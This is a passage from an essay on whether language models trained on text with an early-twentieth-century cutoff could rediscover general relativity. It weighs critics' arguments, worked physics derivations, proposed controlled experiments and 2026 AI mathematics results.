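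If $p$ is 20%, as in the earlier example, one failure lowers the probability that the system is capable from 10% to 8%. Ten independent failures lower it to about 1%.

A failure is even weaker evidence about language models in general. For that question, $p$ is the chance that the model tested would succeed if some language models can originate theories. For a model as small as GPT-1900, which mostly failed, $p$ is presumably close to zero. Some critics, however, expect even the largest language models to fail.

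### The jump that Zahavy thinks is missing

Zahavy argues that language models lack abduction, which is forming a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Astronomers reasoned this way when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit and they proposed that a planet nobody had seen was the cause. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished abduction from deduction and induction. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result, as when astronomers calculate an orbit from Newton's law. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases and their results.

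His argument has five steps:

1. General relativity rests on axioms, such as the equivalence principle, that somebody had to find.
2. Induction couldn't supply them, because hardly any data disagreed with Newton.
3. Deduction couldn't supply them, because it only draws consequences from axioms one already has.
4. Einstein found them by abduction, which he did by imagining physical experiences such as falling off a roof.
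5. A language model has only text and no physical experience to draw on, so it can't make this jump.

The scarcity of data is the best-supported step. Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds per century are less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet travels in that time. Zahavy adds that a system looking for the shortest description of the data would rather patch Newton's theory than adopt a new geometry. History supports him. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might fall with distance as $1/r^{2+\delta}$ instead of $1/r^2$. A nearly circular orbit then turns by about $\pi\delta$ radians on each revolution. Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 0.10 arcseconds, or $5.0\times10^{-7}$ radians, so

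$$\delta \approx \frac{5.0\times10^{-7}}{\pi} \approx 1.6\times10^{-7}.$$

Hall needed only one extra number, whereas general relativity needed curved spacetime. Within about a decade, the moon's motion had ruled his proposal out.

Mercury's discrepancy was small, but astronomers had measured it to within about two arcseconds, so they knew it was real. A system that gave weight to well-established errors, however small, would have had reason to look for an explanation.

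The step about deduction is true by definition, but Zahavy uses the term too broadly. He accepts that an AI could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as a program finds a bug in code. He also classes the idea of a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's theory as a deduction. This is an analogy, since nothing guarantees that gravity works like electromagnetism. If a language model can draw that analogy, it can already do some of the creative work.

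The evidence that Einstein relied on imagined experience is his own testimony. He recalled that his happiest thought was of a man falling from a roof, and said that words didn't seem to play any role in his thinking. That is reasonable evidence of how Einstein thought, but the argument also assumes there was no other way to reach the idea.

Part of it can be reached with algebra. Suppose a body with inertial mass $m_i$ and gravitational mass $m_g$ moves in a uniform field $g$ while some other force $F$ pushes it. Newton's law gives

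$$m_i\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = m_g\,g + F.$$

Now measure its position from inside a falling lift, so that $x' = x - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. The equation becomes

$$m_i\frac{d^2x'}{dt^2} = F + (m_g - m_i)\,g.$$

Because inertial and gravitational mass are equal, gravity disappears for someone in free fall. Newton's *Principia* contains much the same result, as a corollary to the laws of motion, and a model could find it there without any experience of falling. Einstein added the assumption that no experiment, including one with light, could distinguish free fall from the absence of gravity. That guess doesn't follow from the algebra. It doesn't come from the feeling of falling either, because nobody can feel light bend by less than the width of a proton.

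The last step, that a model trained on text can't make the jump, is mostly an assumption, because Zahavy reports no experiment on it. He cites the orbital-mechanics study, in which a network predicted planets well but learned the wrong force laws. That network wasn't trained on text, so the study isn't evidence of what text leaves out. He also accepts that solving ARC puzzles, which involve inferring a hidden rule from a few pairs of grids, requires abduction. OpenAI's o3 model solved about three-quarters of one version of ARC in December 2024. Models can therefore do some abduction, but it isn't known whether they can do it when the hypothesis needs a concept nobody has yet written down.

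Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, highlights a different part of Zahavy's paper, on the role of strong beliefs. Kepler believed that the sun must be central, and Leslie adds that Michael Faraday, as a Christian, expected apparently separate forces to be unified. Einstein similarly would not accept that gravity and electromagnetism followed different rules. Such a belief may explain the discovery better than bodily experience does, but it also weakens the case against language models. Physicists had written a great deal about the unity of nature by 1906, so a model could learn that conviction from text, though this does not show that it could act on it for eight years.

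As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems interactive world models, which are programs that generate a scene and change it in response to actions. He contrasts them with video generators such as Google's Veo, which in his view show an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in the training videos. Google's Genie, by contrast, lets an agent act on the scene. A future version might let an AI cut a lift's cable and see what happens inside the lift.

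The simulation would presumably show objects floating in the lift, which the algebra above already implies. It couldn't correctly show light bending unless it had learned relativity. The AI would then have to turn what it saw into axioms, a step Zahavy calls the "critical bottleneck". In a knowledge-cutoff test, the simulator might also give the AI a hint, because modern video includes astronauts floating in orbit.

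### Collins and the scientific community

Collins also thinks language models lack something essential, which for him is membership of a community. He locates human intelligence in groups, just as English exists among its speakers and no individual controls how it develops. Scientists at the frontier have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, inventing new language as they go. Collins expects AI to do well in "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, where researchers already agree on the entities and relationships but can't explore them all.

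*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) supports this with a study of gravitational-wave physicists. Collins sent them a professional-looking paper by a university physicist that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They recognised it as fringe work and chose not to follow it up, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements largely through conversation, which a model trained on writing has no access to.

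This is good evidence about how scientists decide what to ignore, but weaker evidence about where new ideas come from. In 1905, Einstein was a patent examiner who discussed physics with a few friends. He had no circle of specialists, and most physicists had never heard of him.

In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, but about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle, or to corrections made by hand, and not to better reasoning. That may be right for a puzzle people had discussed online, but it doesn't explain how a model could solve a mathematical problem that nobody had solved, because there would be no solution for it to read.

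They concede that unforeseen developments could undermine their arguments. AI agents might, for example, form a community of their own. Du and Chung's six agents already publish papers for one another, and in some experiments cooperating agents have drifted from ordinary language into protocols suited to their task. Those protocols are new language only in a limited sense. A harder test would be whether a group of agents could coin a concept such as "spacetime" and then use it to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

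### AI physics and theory building

One reason nobody has seen an AI produce a new physical theory may be that few people have been building systems for that purpose. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) compares the history of physics with that of AI. In physics, people first predicted eclipses from repeating patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later built theories on general principles. AI started with programs such as BACON, which looked for explicit equations. Its best-known recent successes, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make excellent predictions without providing a readable equation.

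Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They find AI examples of the first two kinds but none of a new framework or principle in physics. They describe this as a rough trend caused by incentives and practical choices, so it isn't evidence that AI can't build theories. Some of their own examples don't fit the trend, including formulas for the scattering of particles that language models found in 2026. In mathematics, their example of a new framework unifies many formulas for constants such as π and came from work assisted by an algorithm.

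Shalyt and colleagues think the hard part is estimating which idea will be worth the effort. They don't think models lack creativity, since a large enough search will produce plenty of novel ideas. Leading physicists often have a feel for which ideas are promising but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. They also point out that developers train models towards plausible, mainstream answers, whereas Einstein held on to an unusual idea for years.

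This account fits the water-wave experiment, in which one agent set aside a formula that had passed 227 of 233 tests. It also suggests a less drastic remedy than Zahavy's. Shalyt and colleagues would give AI systems algebra software so that they can try out provisional principles, derive their consequences and revise any that lead to contradictions.

### Simpler reasons for failing

Testers would have to rule out more ordinary explanations before accepting any of these. Vintage models are tiny, and even Talkie, one of the largest, was trained with thousands of times less computing than a leading modern model. Much of their training text is badly transcribed, and their post-training is improvised. With these limitations, GPT-1900 would probably have failed even if text contained everything needed to discover relativity.

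Nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too. There were roughly a thousand academic physicists at the time, and one of them found general relativity, with Hilbert reaching the equations late on. Suppose a model were as good as a typical physicist and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt. The chance that it would fail 100 times in a row is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 90\%,$$

and testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. Failure therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than an ordinary physicist. Of course, the test asks for Einstein's achievement, and a model that fails hasn't shown that it can match that either.

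A model may also fail because it has no instruments and no way to calculate. The lack of instruments is a good explanation for missing Planck's quantum, which depended on new measurements, but a poor one for missing the equivalence principle, which needed none. The inability to calculate matters more. Even Einstein and Grossmann, working together, made an error in their calculations that took two years to find. A small model that makes a mistake every few lines couldn't get through such a calculation even if it had the right idea.

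Current models can do much of this work with suitable tools. In *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity*, Hell and Thiele connected Claude to the algebra program Maple. They gave Claude a description of a theory of gravity and a fully worked example, then asked it to repeat the derivation for a slightly different theory. Claude solved most of the test problems. This agrees with Zahavy's view that a model could derive the consequences of general relativity once it had the premises.

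### Separating the causes

The most useful control is to teach the model the theory it failed to find. If a vintage model fails to find general relativity, testers could teach it the equivalence principle and the field equations, then ask how far starlight bends near the sun. To prevent it from copying a worked answer, they could change the theory slightly, as Hell and Thiele did. If the model can't use the theory after being taught it, its earlier failure is no evidence about its ability to invent theories. If it can, a lack of calculating ability becomes a less likely explanation for the failure, although inventing a theory may still take a larger model than using one.

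Testers should also try an easy discovery from the same period. With a cutoff at the end of 1906, a good choice would be Max von Laue's 1907 result that Einstein's rule for combining velocities explains Fizeau's measurement of light in flowing water. The rule and the measurement were both in print by the cutoff, and the algebra takes a few lines. A model that can't find this connection has no realistic chance of finding general relativity.

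Other comparisons would change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause of failure | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't use the theory | Teach it the theory and set new problems | It fails those as well |
| The model is too small to invent | Train several sizes on the same text | Larger models make more of the easy discoveries |
| The text is poor | Train the same design on clean and bad transcriptions | The clean version makes more discoveries |
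| Post-training is weak | Post-train one base model in several ways | Success depends on the method |
| It has no tools | Add algebra software or laboratory help | It succeeds only with them |
| It has no physical experience, as Zahavy argues | Add an interactive simulator to one of two identical models | Only that model proposes the equivalence principle |
| It has no community, as Collins argues | Compare one agent with a group that has the same total computing | Only the group develops a useful new concept |
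| The target is too rare an achievement | Give people and models the same unfamiliar problem and equal time | Nearly all the people fail too |

A failure could have several causes at once. A larger model trained on bad text might do no better than a small one, and testers might wrongly conclude that size didn't matter. They would need to test different combinations of at least model size and text quality. The comparison with humans would have to use an invented world, because every physicist today knows about relativity.

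### New mathematics in 2026

Large modern models don't have most of these handicaps, so their results are better evidence about what language models can do. In mathematics, they have solved many problems that people couldn't.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture about distances that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Take $n$ points on a flat surface and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. A square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart gives nearly $2n$ pairs. A finer grid does better. If one unit equals five grid steps, each point far from the edge has 12 others at the right distance, because $5^2 + 0^2$ and $3^2 + 4^2$ are both 25. That makes nearly $6n$ pairs for a large grid. Erdős thought that no arrangement could beat a total of about

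$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The model found arrangements whose totals grow faster, using ideas from algebraic number theory, as Physics World reports.

Mathematicians and journalists disagreed about how original this was. OpenAI's announcement quoted the number theorist Arul Shankar, who said that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Hulick, in *How AI solved an open math problem*, calls it a breakthrough for mathematics but not really for AI. Zhang reports that Mullainathan thinks the model's small new abstractions went beyond brute-force search but fell short of Einstein's leap. This seems the fairest description. The two subjects were already connected, since counting points on a grid involves number theory, but mathematicians had failed for decades to take the connection this far.

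That same month, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Later, in July, Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was hard to understand at first. People then worked out the geometry behind it and generalised it, so the model had given mathematicians something new to think about.

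In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers form 372 families of related results and that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release is unusually informative because it includes the number of problems tried, which discovery tests often leave out.

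### From mathematics to physical theories

These results make it much harder to conclude from the failures of vintage models that language models in general cannot make scientific breakthroughs. They show that AI can carry out very long arguments, apply methods from one field to another and construct objects nobody had thought of, all of which would help a physicist.

They also bear on Zahavy's argument. He designed his remedy for physics and accepts that mathematics may need a different kind of experience, but he says every field requires the jump. If the abstractions in the Erdős disproof count as small jumps, a model can make some jumps without an interactive world model. Zahavy gives no way to measure the size of a jump, so it isn't clear how much of his claim this refutes. Leslie complains that enthusiasts can answer any criticism of AI with "not yet". Sceptics could similarly dismiss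 each success as too small to count, so both sides would do better to say in advance what result would settle the question.

Collins's position survives more easily, because he already expected computers to solve mathematical problems that people can't. Mathematics is a closed space in his terms, because the axioms and the question are fixed and a proof establishes the answer.

A new theory of physics differs in all three respects. Erdős had stated his problem precisely, whereas nobody in 1906 had posed the problem of finding a geometry for gravity. A mathematician can also keep the usual axioms, but Einstein had to replace some of Newton's. And a consistent theory can still be false. Nordström's 1913 theory of gravity is mathematically consistent, but it wrongly predicts that starlight isn't bent and that Mercury's orbit turns backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century. A proof checker could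 verify the derivation of those predictions as easily as Einstein's. Only observation could show which theory was right, and nobody measured the bending of starlight until 1919.

Mathematical skill is easier to apply to physics when physicists have already set the problem. In early 2026 a language model helped with a calculation of how particles scatter. According to Anthropic (2026), people identified the problem and the model found a simple general formula in complicated expressions. The main physical result was that a certain scattering strength isn't zero, which would have been interesting even without the formula. Anthropic calls the model's contribution useful but distinguishes it from "the conceptual leap of knowing where to look".

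Better mathematics could still lead indirectly to new physics. A system that can work out a theory's consequences in hours would have time to try many bad principles, so it might not need Einstein's instinct for picking the right one. This would work best where existing data can rule out the bad ones, and less well for quantum gravity, where the decisive experiments may be far beyond current technology.

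Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could fail to find a new theory on the scale of general relativity because no simple, testable one remains. They think it is too early to conclude this, but suggest how a failure could become evidence for it. If AI systems found the laws of invented worlds and rediscovered historical theories under a strict cutoff, yet still produced nothing comparable about the real world, the limit might lie in the remaining problems rather than in the AI. No system has yet rediscovered those historical theories under a strict cutoff.
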